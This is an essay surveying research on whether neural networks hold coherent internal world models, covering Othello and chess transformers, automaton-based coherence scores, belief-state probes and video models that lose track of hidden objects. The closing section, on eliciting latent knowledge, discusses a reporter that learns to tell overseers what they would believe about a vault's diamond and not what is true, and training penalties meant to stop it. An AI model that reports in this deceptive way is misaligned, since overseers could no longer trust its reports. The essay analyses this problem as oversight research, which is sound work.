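*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report on the forum LessWrong, argues that Othello-GPT computes its board from many rules, each covering a small part of it. One such rule moves B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" if somebody has played A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is blank. The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers then have to correct the error.

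The researchers found similar rules for choosing moves. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, and individual neurons in three layers detected about 75% of them almost perfectly. Other neurons responded mainly to the move number, which helps because corner squares are rarely legal early in the game.

Commenters on the report objected that a parallel network could hardly work any other way. Updating a board move by move can take 60 steps, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. Even an exact algorithm would look like many local checks if a network ran them all at once. The objection is a good one, but whether the rules produce a consistent board matters more to an overseer than whether they are elegant.

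Nanda and colleagues found that, from around the middle of the game, the network often worked out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it finished representing the full board. Their probes also became less accurate late in the game. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its late moves correctly, with an average error of 0.11, compared with 1.99 without the edit. The network seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves, so that representation might matter less in some positions than in others.

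### Two histories that lead to one state

Testing a text generator's output can show whether the rules it follows are coherent, without finding those rules inside the network. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a world as a deterministic finite automaton, which has a finite list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each legal token. Its test comes from the Myhill-Nerode theorem in formal language theory. Two histories have exactly the same legal continuations if they lead to the same state, and differ in at least one if they lead to different states.

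Suppose a box has room for two balls. A text records P when somebody puts a ball in and W when a minute passes, and nobody takes a ball out. The world has three states, because the box can hold zero, one or two balls. W is always legal, while P is legal only if the box isn't full. The histories PW and WP both lead to one ball, so the same continuations must be legal after both.

No single next token distinguishes an empty box from a box with one ball, because P and W are legal in both. A longer continuation, such as PP, does. The Myhill-Nerode boundary between the two states is the set of distinguishing continuations that don't begin with a shorter distinguishing continuation. Those with up to three tokens are PP, WPP and PWP.

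A hypothetical faulty generator treats the box as full only if two balls went in in a row. Otherwise it gives W a probability of 60% and P 40%. Its top prediction is always W, which is always legal, so it gets 100% on a test of top predictions. The two scores that Vafa and colleagues propose reveal the fault.

| Histories | Balls in the box | Continuations the generator allows | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
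| W and WW | None after both | The same after both | Compression 1 |
| PW and WP | One after both | PP after PW but not after WP | Compression 0 |
| PPW and PWP | Two after both | P after PWP but not after PPW | Compression 0 |
| WW and WP | None and one | PP and PWP only after WW, but WPP after both | Distinction recall 2/3 |

The compression score measures how often a generator treats two histories alike when they lead to the same state. It averages 1/3 here. Distinction recall is the share of the true boundary that the generator reproduces, and distinction precision is the share of the generator's boundary that is correct. Precision is 1 in the last row because both differences the generator makes are real.

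For real networks, the boundaries are too large to list, so Vafa and colleagues sample 30 continuations. They count a token as allowed if the network gives it a probability above 1%. A single disagreement gives a pair of histories a compression score of zero.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

They applied this test to directions for taxi rides. Their map of Manhattan had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training text gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns by compass direction. They trained one transformer on the shortest routes, another on the shortest routes through simulated traffic, and a third on random walks. For origins and destinations that were not paired in the training data, the transformer trained on the shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

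| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first column is rounded, and every network made some errors. The probes were linear and were applied to the last layer. All three networks seem to have learned the map by either of the first two measures, but none reliably gave the same continuations after two histories that led to the same place.

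The researchers also drew a map from each network's directions. They started with the real intersections and added a false street only when a route required one. This method favoured the networks, but the maps still contained streets that crossed over others and streets labelled northwest that ran east. For comparison, the researchers took correct routes and changed one turn in some of them, so that the share of faulty routes matched the random-walk network's. The resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan. This comparison somewhat favours their conclusion, because a faulty route from the network may contain several wrong turns.

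Detours show the practical cost. At each turn, with some fixed probability, the researchers replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it rated lowest. A 1% chance of replacement reduced the share of valid routes from the shortest-path network from 99% to 66%, and a 10% chance reduced it to 6%. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, so the chance of a typical route having no replacements at 1% is

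0.99³⁸ ≈ 68%

This is about the same as the share of routes that stayed valid, so the network seems to have recovered from hardly any detours.

The random-walk network was much more robust. When each turn had a 75% chance of being replaced, 51% of its routes were still valid, or 74% if the replacement turn was random. Yet its compression score was only 0.50, so a middling score doesn't mean a network will fail in practice. The score counts every disagreement equally, even when a turn's probability is 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after the other.

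### Why a probe score and a coherence score can disagree

The probe and the compression test measure different things. A high probe score shows that a particular probe can recover a particular variable from a particular layer, on histories like those in the test. High coherence scores show that the generator's output is consistent with the true states its histories lead to, but they don't show where the network stores the state or whether anyone could read it.

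The taxi networks had high probe scores but low compression scores. Their probes needed only the current intersection, while the continuations in the compression test also depend on the destination. A continuation can also go wrong at any later turn, including through mistakes unrelated to the current position. If only the next turn counts, the random-walk network's compression score rises from 0.50 to 1.00. The histories in the compression test also came from random walks, which were less familiar to the two networks trained on shortest routes. A probe can also read a variable that the generator doesn't use, as in the one-layer Othello network.

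Othello-GPT shows the opposite combination. Vafa and colleagues measured a compression score of 0.98 and a distinction recall of 1.00 for the original network. The network was consistent, but a linear probe for black and white was wrong on a fifth of the squares because it targeted the wrong variable. The network also played almost perfectly after detours, so a network that may be a collection of local rules can still have a coherent world.

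A second network, which Li and colleagues had trained on human championship games, scored 0.00 on compression. Its much smaller dataset may partly explain the score. Strong players also avoid many legal moves, so a network that imitates them can't easily distinguish a bad move from an illegal one.

The automaton test has a more basic limit for an overseer, which is that it treats two histories as leading to the same state if the same continuations are legal after both. Once a recording has replaced the camera's picture in the vault, a predictor could therefore get perfect scores without representing the diamond. Only a probe or another method that reads the activations could show whether the predictor represents it.

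### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

A network may also have a coherent world for its training task but fail to use it for a new one. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with planets. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position, and its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to

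m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them.

The force predictions were poor. A program searched for a formula that fitted them and returned a different one for each of five samples. In one formula, force depended on cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not involve distance. The same search found Newton's law when the predictions came from a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities.

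Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample seems too strong. All five samples came from the predictions of one fine-tuned network, and a search that finds no simple formula that fits well could return a different bad one for each sample. The poor predictions are still good evidence that the network didn't have force in a form that fine-tuning could easily use.

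A network can predict an orbit without representing force. Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a force, gravity. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) shows that small changes in training determine whether a transformer learns Kepler's description or Newton's.

Liu and colleagues first examined how the original network represented positions. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so it had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only partly, since the best linear prediction of a coordinate from these tokens had an R² of 0.86. They therefore used continuous coordinates, and added noise to the past positions during training to stop small errors from accumulating.

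When the network could use 100 past positions, the size and shape of the ellipse were linearly decodable with an R² of about 0.998, compared with about 0.9 for force. When it could use only two, R² was 0.999 for force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. The network with the longer history also predicted orbits more accurately.

An overseer who probed only for force might wrongly conclude that the longer-history network had no good model of the orbit. But even the weaker scores are high, so the difference is one of degree. Liu and colleagues also probed the activations without editing them, so they didn't show that either network uses these variables.

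The 2025 study's result for Othello is more worrying. The researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned networks on 100 examples, and checked whether the networks gave the same label to move histories that led to the same board. They repeated this with many sets of labels. Transformers trained on Othello scored 0.70 out of 1 for treating equal boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different ones. Untrained transformers scored 0.71 and 0.84.

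The trained networks were particularly bad at distinguishing boards with the same legal next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned another kind of network to output the whole board, it often got discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. Training a network to predict the next move may therefore preserve facts less well when they don't immediately affect the output, and overseers most need those facts.

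Othello training still helped with some new tasks. After fine-tuning, the trained transformer predicted which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for an untrained one. The board's state evidently helped the transformer learn, even if the transformer didn't rely on it when given only 100 arbitrary labels.

### An opponent that looks for illegal moves

An average over ordinary histories can miss rare ones in which a generator fails. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for such failures in 24 transformers trained on chess. An adversary played white against each network. At every turn, it tried all its legal moves and chose the one that led the network to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. Because the adversary's moves were all legal, any illegal reply was the network's error.

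On ordinary test games, the networks with the most training data made legal moves at least 99.7% of the time. Against the adversary, the network trained on 10 million random games failed in 97% of games. In about half of these failures, it wrongly predicted that the game had ended, and most of the others were illegal moves. A network trained on 16 million human games failed in about 39% of games, but in 86% when each game started with 60 random legal moves. It had apparently learned to stay close to normal play more than it had learned the rules.

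This kind of test is relevant to the vault because the search there also tries many sequences and keeps the ones that score well. If the predictor wrongly forecasts a safe diamond for a few strange plans, the search may find exactly those plans, even if the predictor is highly accurate on average.

Balogh and Jelasity also fitted probes for the board. When they trained a probe together with the network, it identified almost every square correctly, but the network was no harder to defeat. Choosing moves that made the probe less accurate was a weak attack. Even when this attack worked against the networks trained on the most data, the illegal move the network played was usually illegal on the probe's board too, so the probe's board was accurate enough to rule out that move.

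They conclude that the internal representation of the board has no causal role in most of these networks. Their evidence is suggestive, but they didn't edit that representation, as the Othello researchers did, and they probed only the last layer. A network could use the representation in its middle layers to choose a move and still carry an unused copy to the last layer.

### Reading a belief about a hidden state

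In all these games, the moves determine the state exactly, but in many texts the words so far leave it uncertain, so a generator can at best represent how probable each state is. Researchers call this set of probabilities a belief state.

Suppose nobody recorded whether the box started empty or with one ball, and both are equally likely. Each minute, if there is room, somebody adds a ball with probability 1/2. Bayes' rule gives the following beliefs.

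| Text so far | No balls | One ball | Two balls | Chance that P comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| P | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| PW | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| PWW | 0 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 1/10 |
| PWWP | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each W makes it more likely that the box is full, because if it had room, somebody would probably have added a ball. The three probabilities add up to 1, so each belief is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state.

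Adam Shai and colleagues looked for these points in the 2024 paper *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream*. They trained small transformers on text from random processes with hidden states and calculated the correct belief about the hidden state after each history. A linear map from the residual stream recovered these beliefs, even for a process whose beliefs form a fractal in the triangle. For another process, the information was spread over several layers.

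The decoded beliefs also contained information about the future beyond the next token. This is useful to an overseer because different states can give the same next-token probabilities. For example, a box that is certainly empty and a box that certainly has one ball both give P a probability of 1/2. Distinguishing them helps the network predict later tokens, but tracking a hidden fact doesn't improve predictions if the text never depends on it again. The evidence also comes from small processes with known rules, for which researchers could calculate every correct answer.

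### Places, puzzles and written worlds in large language models

Large language models train on texts about the real world, where nobody can list all the states. In their 2023 paper *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for simpler facts. They fed Llama-2 models the names of places, historical figures and artworks, along with news headlines, and fitted linear probes to the activations. The probes could predict the latitude and longitude of the places, and dates for the figures, artworks and headlines.

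A rough map of the world can therefore be decoded from the models, but this doesn't show that they use it to answer questions about distance or routes. Texts often mention nearby places together, so a network could learn something like a map from which names occur in similar texts. To test the map's coherence, researchers would have to check whether a model's answers about many pairs of places fit one set of positions, and whether editing a place's position changes all the related answers.

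In 2024, Vafa and colleagues tested the coherence of large language models using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to determine the seating. They then gave it two different sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible and asked whether a further statement could be true. Its compression score on this test was only 0.21, and the eight models tested scored between 0.08 and 0.53.

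These scores sound worse than they are. A model failed if its two answers differed for any of five further statements. If a model simply made independent mistakes on 16% of questions, its answers to one statement would agree with probability 1 − 2 × 0.16 × 0.84 ≈ 0.73, and its score would be

0.73⁵ ≈ 0.21

GPT-4's score therefore doesn't distinguish an incoherent world from a coherent one with frequent slips. All eight models are also far behind current ones.

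*From Word to World* (2025) reports that language models trained to simulate text environments can keep a coherent state over long interactions. But this depended on how complex the environment was and how well the training data covered the behaviour in the test.

A model can also write its world down as a program, which an overseer could read without a probe. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (November 2026) compared such programs with reference versions of games. Of 134 programs that passed checks that they ran properly, only 28 exactly matched the reference's structure. The models added structure more often than they left it out.

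Some of these differences may be harmless, because a game can have several reasonable descriptions. But the models also disagreed about basic properties of less formal situations. Claude's programs included random events in 10 of 11 cases, while GPT-5.6 Sol's did in 1 of 11. An overseer could inspect either program line by line, but would still need to test whether the model's own predictions match it.

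## Testing whether a video model keeps track of what the camera cannot see

A program's variables keep their values whether or not anything displays them, but a video model is not guaranteed to keep track of an object that leaves the picture. This matters more to an overseer than any probe score for visible things, because no reader can extract a fact from a model that has stopped tracking it. If a generator stops tracking the ball once it rolls behind the box, a direct translator has nothing to translate. A powerful enough reader could still use the earlier frames to work out where the ball should be, but the overseer would then depend on what the reader has learned about trapdoors rather than what the generator has learned.

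A video model may get a fact about something hidden from the camera wrong for two reasons. Its activations may not represent the fact, or they may represent it without the generated frames depending on it. A test that scores finished videos detects both failures but can't tell them apart.

### Processes that should continue out of sight

*Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, March 2026) introduced STEVO-Bench, a benchmark of 225 tasks in which something should keep changing while the camera can't see it, such as a jug filling a glass, a match burning or an air mattress deflating. The video model receives a starting picture and a prompt with two instructions. One starts the process, for example by having a finger tip over the first domino. The other blocks the view with cardboard or a curtain, or turns off the light, and later restores the view. Models that accept camera commands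 receive a camera path that turns away from the scene and then back.

Five automatic judges, all based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, each answer one yes-or-no question about the video. Two check that the process started and that the view was blocked for long enough. The other three check that the process continued while hidden, that it obeyed physics, and that nothing else changed without a cause. A video succeeds only if it passes all five checks. The table gives the results from March 2026 in per cent. The last four models in the table take camera commands.

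| Model | View blocked | Progress while hidden | Coherence | Physics | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 81.6 | 17.4 | 66.5 | 82.6 | 8.7 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 69.4 | 13.1 | 69.7 | 85.5 | 8.1 |
| Wan 2.2 | 46.2 | 7.7 | 58.4 | 52.0 | 0.9 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 31.2 | 4.1 | 59.1 | 42.1 | 0.9 |
| CogVideoX 1.5 | 22.2 | 1.4 | 67.1 | 68.5 | 0.5 |
| Genie 3 | 84.7 | 2.9 | 27.3 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 55.4 | 0.0 | 88.2 | 72.2 | 0.0 |
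| LingBot-World | 35.6 | 3.4 | 76.3 | 40.7 | 0.0 |
| Gen3C | 90.6 | 0.0 | 82.4 | 30.6 | 0.0 |

The best generators could usually produce the same processes in full view. Averaged over Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro, the rate of progress was 84.6% when the process was visible and 17.4% when it was hidden, and full success fell from 46.2% to 12.4%. (Both hidden figures are higher than the models' averages in the table, 15.3% and 8.4%, so this comparison presumably used only some of the tasks.) In one Veo 3 video, an air mattress with an open valve stopped deflating when the light went off.

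Some of the low scores may come from videos that never hid the process. CogVideoX blocked the view in only 22.2% of tasks, so its score of 1.4% is weak evidence about hidden processes. Missing occlusion can't explain Veo 3's score, because Veo 3 blocked the view in 81.6% of tasks and started the process in 88.0%, so it did both in at least 69.6%. Even if every video that progressed was among these, only 25% of them would have progressed.

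The judges are also imperfect. On a sample of 180 videos, the progress judge agreed with individual human annotators 79.5% of the time, slightly more often than the annotators agreed with each other. With that much disagreement, small differences between models are unreliable, but a drop from 84.6% to 17.4% under the same judge is too large to dismiss.

The models that accept camera commands mostly froze the scene while the camera was turned away. When they did produce movement, they often ignored the command to turn. Ma and colleagues suspect the training data is the cause, since much of the footage with elaborate camera movement comes from renderings of static scenes. A separate memory for past views didn't help. VMem, which has one, reproduced the starting picture almost perfectly when the camera returned, even when something like pouring water should have changed the scene.

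### Scores of newer models

Newer models have not clearly done better. *Evolve in Panorama, Render in View* (Jiang, He and colleagues, November 2026) reports a STEVO-Bench progress rate of 17.6% for its model, PanoEvo, and 14.5% for ReMind, another recent model. PanoEvo's rate is almost the same as Veo 3's in March, although PanoEvo was tested with a turning camera rather than a curtain. The paper's comparison omits Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro and doesn't report how many videos passed every check.

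*Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, June 2026) introduced a larger benchmark, WRBench, which covers 9,600 videos from 23 generators. In one task, a cat should jump onto a bed while the camera looks elsewhere. WRBench scores whether the cat is on the bed only if the cat left the picture and came back recognisably. Without this check, a generator can look consistent simply by keeping everything in view. Only 2,073 of the videos passed it. Hailuo 2.3, which takes only a written prompt, tended to keep its subject on screen, so the subject left and returned in just 6.3% of its videos. The figure was 73.0% for Gen3C, which builds a 3D record of the scene from a source video.

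For the returned objects, most models scored between 0.55 and 0.7 on whether the object was in the right state. These scores are average probabilities from a judge model, not success rates. Objects that should have changed in place, for example by folding or tipping over, scored lower than objects that should have moved.

Lu and colleagues also argue that scale doesn't help, partly because a 14-billion-parameter version of Wan scored 0.62 while a 1.3-billion-parameter version scored 0.66. That gap is too small to support the claim. When Jiang and colleagues merely sharpened PanoEvo's frames, its score for returned objects fell by about as much, from 0.683 to 0.646, and the score recovered when they reduced the resolution again.

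Remembering static things well doesn't ensure that a model keeps track of events either. *WorldMemBench* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in October. HY-WorldPlay scored highest on all seven measures of how well a model preserves people, objects and surroundings, but it started only 31.7% of the events it was supposed to show.

A frozen object at least gives a viewer a sign that something is wrong. *World Observer* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a more deceptive failure, the "impostor", in which an object comes back into view in a plausible state that doesn't follow from what happened. An overseer watching the video would have no reason to doubt it.

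All of these benchmarks test whether a generator shows a hidden fact. The title of the WRBench paper goes further than its evidence, because a generator might represent the cat on the bed and still copy the cat's old position from earlier frames. Because the models succeed when a process is in full view, Ma and colleagues infer that they have internal knowledge of how it should unfold. But a generator can have learned how mattresses deflate without representing how flat a particular hidden mattress is by now. Lin (2026) argues in *Persistent Computational State* that some benchmark failures have a cause outside the network, because the software that runs these models often discards their internal state between requests.

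A correct water level after the interruption doesn't prove that the model tracked it continuously either. Many generators process all the frames of a clip together, so they can use the frames before the interruption directly when generating the frames after it. Such a generator could work out the final water level without having represented the level during the interruption.

### Asking a predictor about a hidden region

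To find out what a model holds, researchers have to look inside it or at its prediction for the hidden region itself. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, did both in October, mainly with V-JEPA 2. This model predicts representations and generates no pictures, so the results apply to video generators only by analogy. The test examines its predictor, the part that fills in vectors for hidden regions, and has five steps:

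1. Render two versions of a clip in which a ball moves along a row. At a chosen moment, the ball continues in one version and vanishes in the other. The versions differ only in the band along the ball's path after that moment.
2. Remove this band from the encoder's input from that moment on, and have the predictor fill it in.
3. Run the encoder on both complete versions, which gives the vectors for the band with the ball and without it.
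4. For each slot of 0.27 seconds, check which of the two the prediction is closer to. Repeat this for 60 pairs.
5. Run the same test with a ball that never appeared, to measure how often the prediction is closer to "ball present" for no good reason.

The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the prediction was closer to "ball present", for the middle of three model sizes. The columns show the time since the ball was last visible. The "copy" rows show what a model would score by repeating the vectors from the last moment the ball was visible.

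| Case | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 92 | 0 | 18 | 3 |
| Moving ball, never shown | 30 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Moving ball, copy | 98 | 100 | 92 | 58 |
| Stationary ball | 100 | 83 | 63 | 52 |
| Stationary ball, never shown | 67 | 23 | 7 | 0 |
| Stationary ball, copy | 92 | 80 | 98 | 98 |

The predictor loses track of a moving ball within about 0.3 seconds and keeps track of a stationary one only some of the time. Beyond the first slot, copying its last input would usually have given better predictions.

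A yes-or-no comparison can miss a weak trace of the ball. Let p be the prediction, a the vectors without the ball and b the vectors with it. The position of the prediction on the line from a to b is

position = (p − a)·(b − a) / ‖b − a‖²

which is 0 for "absent" and 1 for "present". Half a second after the moving ball disappeared, the position was 0.43, compared with 0.14 for a ball that never appeared and 0.87 for the copy. So the prediction still contained something about the ball, but not enough to pass the midpoint.

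The result also depends on how much of the rest of the picture is visible. V-JEPA 2 trains with about 90% of each clip hidden, but in this test most of the picture stays visible. When Xie and Alanwar also hid a random 90% of the rest, the middle-sized model kept track of the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, though the other two sizes still lost it within 0.3 seconds. They suspect that when much of the surroundings is visible, the predictor fills the gap from what is around it at that moment and makes little use of what came before. Overseers would face the same problem with any model, because a test that differs from the model's training can make it seem to hold less information than it does.

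### The encoder holds what the predictor leaves out

In another set of clips, a box closes over the ball and moves on. A linear probe on the encoder's vectors for the closed box classified whether the ball was inside with 91% to 100% accuracy for the full 3.5 seconds tested. Xie and Alanwar also tested the predictor's output, using clips where the box opened again. They fitted a probe on the encoder's vectors for the open box and applied it to the predictor's output for the same place. This probe detected the ball in only 2% of scenes after half a second, and in none after longer delays.

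V-JEPA 2's encoder therefore represents the fact, but the next component fails to express it. The encoder's task is easier than tracking the box's contents through time, because it processes the whole clip at once, including the frames from before the box closed.

A new probe fitted on the predictor's output could still distinguish, with at least 99% accuracy, scenes where the ball had gone into the box from scenes where it hadn't. The output therefore contained information about the hidden ball, but in a different form from the one that represents a visible ball. An overseer who had trained a probe only on visible balls would conclude that the box was empty. Training a probe on hidden balls would avoid this mistake, but somebody would have to supply the correct labels.

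The encoder did worse with real hands. Xie and Alanwar added an image of a coin to videos of open palms. A linear probe detected the coin with 75% to 89% accuracy while the palm was open, but with only 56% to 59% accuracy after the hand closed (chance is 50%). Here the encoder itself seems to lose the information that the coin is present, at least in any form a linear probe can read.

Akola and Fouhey (2026), in *Zero-Shot Novel Depth Synthesis Using 3D Foundation Models Scene Representations*, found some hidden geometry of static scenes in networks built for 3D reconstruction rather than video generation. Their readouts predicted the depth of the first four surfaces along each line of sight, including surfaces behind other objects. The average relative error was 0.197 for VGGT and 0.167 for a similar network called WorldMirror, compared with 0.319 for guessing the average. But a network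 can often infer the wall behind a sofa from the wall on either side of it, whereas it can't infer where a ball went from typical room layouts, because that depends on an event.

### Installing an expectation in 3,000 steps

Because the encoder already represented the contents of the box, Xie and Alanwar could train the predictor alone, using synthetic clips in which a ball enters a box that later opens. Before this training, the predictor predicted the ball in a moving box in at most 5% of scenes. After 3,000 training steps, it did so in every scene, for all delays up to 2.9 seconds. It never predicted a ball when the box had not held one. The test clips came from the same renderer as the training clips, which made a high score likely. With backgrounds from natural video, the predictor still predicted the ball in 85% to 97% of scenes.

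The training produced something closer to a habit than to tracking. In the test with the moving ball, the researchers made the last four frames of the band visible again, with no ball in them. The retrained predictor still placed the ball in the hidden part of the band in 65% to 100% of scenes until 1.6 seconds after the ball disappeared.

A related experiment with hands produced an error that matters more for oversight. A predictor trained on clips of coins in closing hands learned to predict that a hand that had held a coin still held it, even when the coin was visibly gone before the hand closed. A reader attached to such a model would keep reporting that the diamond was there after a thief had taken it. Adding clips with removed coins, training the encoder as well and mixing in the box clips corrected the error on new videos, but only three of the new videos included a removed coin.

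The box training also raised the predictor's score on the plausibility benchmark IntPhys from 84.2% to 93.3%. But similar training without the box examples raised it to 94.3%, and the predictor trained that way could not keep a ball in a closed box. A good plausibility score is therefore poor evidence that a model keeps track of hidden objects.

### VideoMAE and Cosmos

VideoMAE, which fills in missing pixels, barely kept track of hidden balls in the same kind of test. Its large version reconstructed the biggest ball for 0.3 seconds, and its smaller versions did not reconstruct it at all.

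Cosmos-Predict1-4B is a generator, and it predicts each part of a video from the parts before it. Xie and Alanwar compared the probability it gave to a box opening with a ball inside and to the same box opening empty. They then subtracted the same comparison for clips in which the ball had left the picture just as the box closed:

memory = [ln P(ball) − ln P(empty)] − [ln P(ball) − ln P(empty)] after the ball left

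The result was +20.7 nats after about one second and +18.7 after two when the box stayed in place, but −2.7 and −10.3 when the box had moved with the ball inside. Cosmos evidently predicts that a ball will be where it was hidden, but not that it will be in a container that has carried it elsewhere.

Without the second control, the moving box would also have seemed to show memory, at +20.1 nats compared with a box that had never held a ball. Cosmos had apparently learned from the earlier frames that the scene contained a ball, but had not connected the ball to the box.

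This experiment measures Cosmos's output probabilities, which is more sensitive than scoring a finished video. It doesn't examine the activations, which might still encode the location of the carried ball. The test also used only 30 scenes per condition, at a lower resolution than in training, and the researchers can't explain why the result for the moving box was negative.

### Generators with an explicit state

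Instead of searching a generator for a hidden state, engineers can build one in. Duan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LiveWorld*, did this in March by separating what happens in the world from what the camera sees:

state(t) = evolve(earlier states)

frame(t) = render(state(t), camera(t))

The state consists of a fixed background, stored as a cloud of 3D points, and the things that move. When a detector finds a moving thing, such as a dog eating, the system places a stationary virtual camera, called a monitor, at that spot. While the main camera is elsewhere, a video model keeps generating video of the dog from the monitor's viewpoint, and the system converts the new frames into 3D points. When the main camera returns, the same video model draws the scene from the stored points.

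On the researchers' own benchmark, LiveWorld showed the right events in 59.1% of checks when the camera first returned, compared with 20.1% for the best competing model. Without the component that updates moving things, LiveWorld's score fell to 18.5%, so the explicit state accounts for most of the advantage. The advantage did not carry over to WRBench, where Lu and colleagues gave LiveWorld 0.600 for the state of objects that came back into view. Gen3C, whose 3D record doesn't update hidden events, scored slightly higher at 0.640.

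An overseer could read LiveWorld's state without a probe, by watching the monitors or inspecting the points. But a monitor shows only what a camera would. If the dog's ball is inside a closed box, the monitor shows the box, and the ball has no points of its own. The video model also continues each monitor's view from a written description of what should happen next, so the state may follow that description even when real events would have gone differently.

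Panoramas have some of the same limits. PanoEvo generates the entire surroundings at every moment and then draws the part that the camera sees, so an overseer could look in any direction. But each panorama shows the view from a single point, so the far side of an obstacle remains hidden. Choi and colleagues generate panoramas from several places at once, including places behind obstacles, but neither system can show the inside of a closed box.

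*WorldRuler* (2026) keeps the states of objects outside the video generator and updates them by explicit rules. Such a system could record that a lever has opened a trapdoor off camera, but only if somebody had supplied the rule connecting the two. An overseer who doesn't know what the lever does can't write that rule. A generator trained on enough footage might learn the connection anyway and represent it in its own activations, where someone who checks only the stored state would miss it.

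## Training a reader to tell the truth where nobody can check

Even if a generator's activations contain the hidden fact, people can train a reporter only on cases they understand, but they need it to report on cases beyond their understanding.

### Two reporters with the same training loss

In the vault example, people watch the footage and label each episode by whether the diamond is still there. They then train a reporter to give the same answers from the predictor's activations. Suppose the predictor represents the diamond's true location in all five episodes below, and people label the first four.

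| Episode | Footage | Diamond there? | Label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Diamond on its pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guard stops a thief at the door | Diamond on its pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thief walks out with the diamond | Empty pedestal | No | No | No | No |
| Thief tapes a photo over the lens | Crooked photo of a diamond | No | No | No | No |
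| Thief feeds the camera a perfect recording | Diamond on its pedestal | No | None | No | Yes |

Suppose each reporter assigns a probability of 99% to the answer in its column. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the label, so both reporters have a loss of −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.010 on each labelled episode, and training does not select between them.

Labelling the fifth episode from the footage would make things worse, because people would write "yes". Christiano and colleagues point out that such mistakes favour the human simulator, which copies them. If 1% of labels are mistakes of this kind, the human simulator's average loss stays at 0.010, while the direct translator's rises to

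0.99 × 0.010 + 0.01 × 4.605 ≈ 0.056

where 4.605 is −ln 0.01.

To define the two reporters precisely, Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net, a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. People have their own Bayes net, with different variables. The direct translator computes each of the person's variables from the predictor's. The human simulator takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor and infers everything else as a person would.

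They look for a solution by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a way of training the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a world in which that training would still produce a human simulator. The world only has to be possible, because the goal is a method that works however the predictor turns out. A counterexample therefore shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, though it might still work on a real network.

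An obvious first step is to improve the labels. One person could operate the vault and try to fool a second person who watches the footage. The operator knows what happened, so the operator's labels would be right even where the viewer is wrong. But training could then produce a reporter that simulates a very well-informed person, which would still miss a trick that no person understands, such as one that corrupts the camera's memory through some unfamiliar behaviour of transistors. AI assistants could teach people more, but explaining a fact to people may take much more computing power than training a network that uses it. In its contest announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC says it suspects that better data can't solve the problem alone and that the training objective must also depend on the reporter's internal structure.

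### Penalties and their counterexamples

If two reporters give the same answers in training, a penalty on some other property could decide between them:

total loss = error on the labels + λ × penalty

One candidate is a penalty on the reader's size. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason about the vault, while the direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. But the less the predictor's concepts resemble human ones, the larger the direct translator has to be, and the human simulator's size doesn't change. Suppose the human simulator takes 100 million weights. If the predictor tracks whole objects, a direct translator might need one million, and the penalty selects it. If the predictor tracks fields, the translator has to build up atoms, molecules and then diamonds from them. That might take a billion weights, in which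 case the penalty selects the human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues consider a penalty on computing time more promising. The predictor has already inferred what is happening, so the direct translator can reuse the result, while the human simulator has to simulate a person's reasoning from the start. The penalty fails if the training questions are easy enough for the human simulator to answer quickly, but they couldn't rule out that a cleverly chosen set of questions might make simulation too slow.

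They also considered penalising a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late. The predictor has to work out what happens to the diamond before it can finish the footage, so a reporter that waits for the finished footage is suspicious. But a competent thief might tamper with the camera first and decide later whether to steal. The predictor could then work out that the person will believe the diamond is safe before it works out whether the diamond is safe, so the human simulator could answer sooner than an honest reporter.

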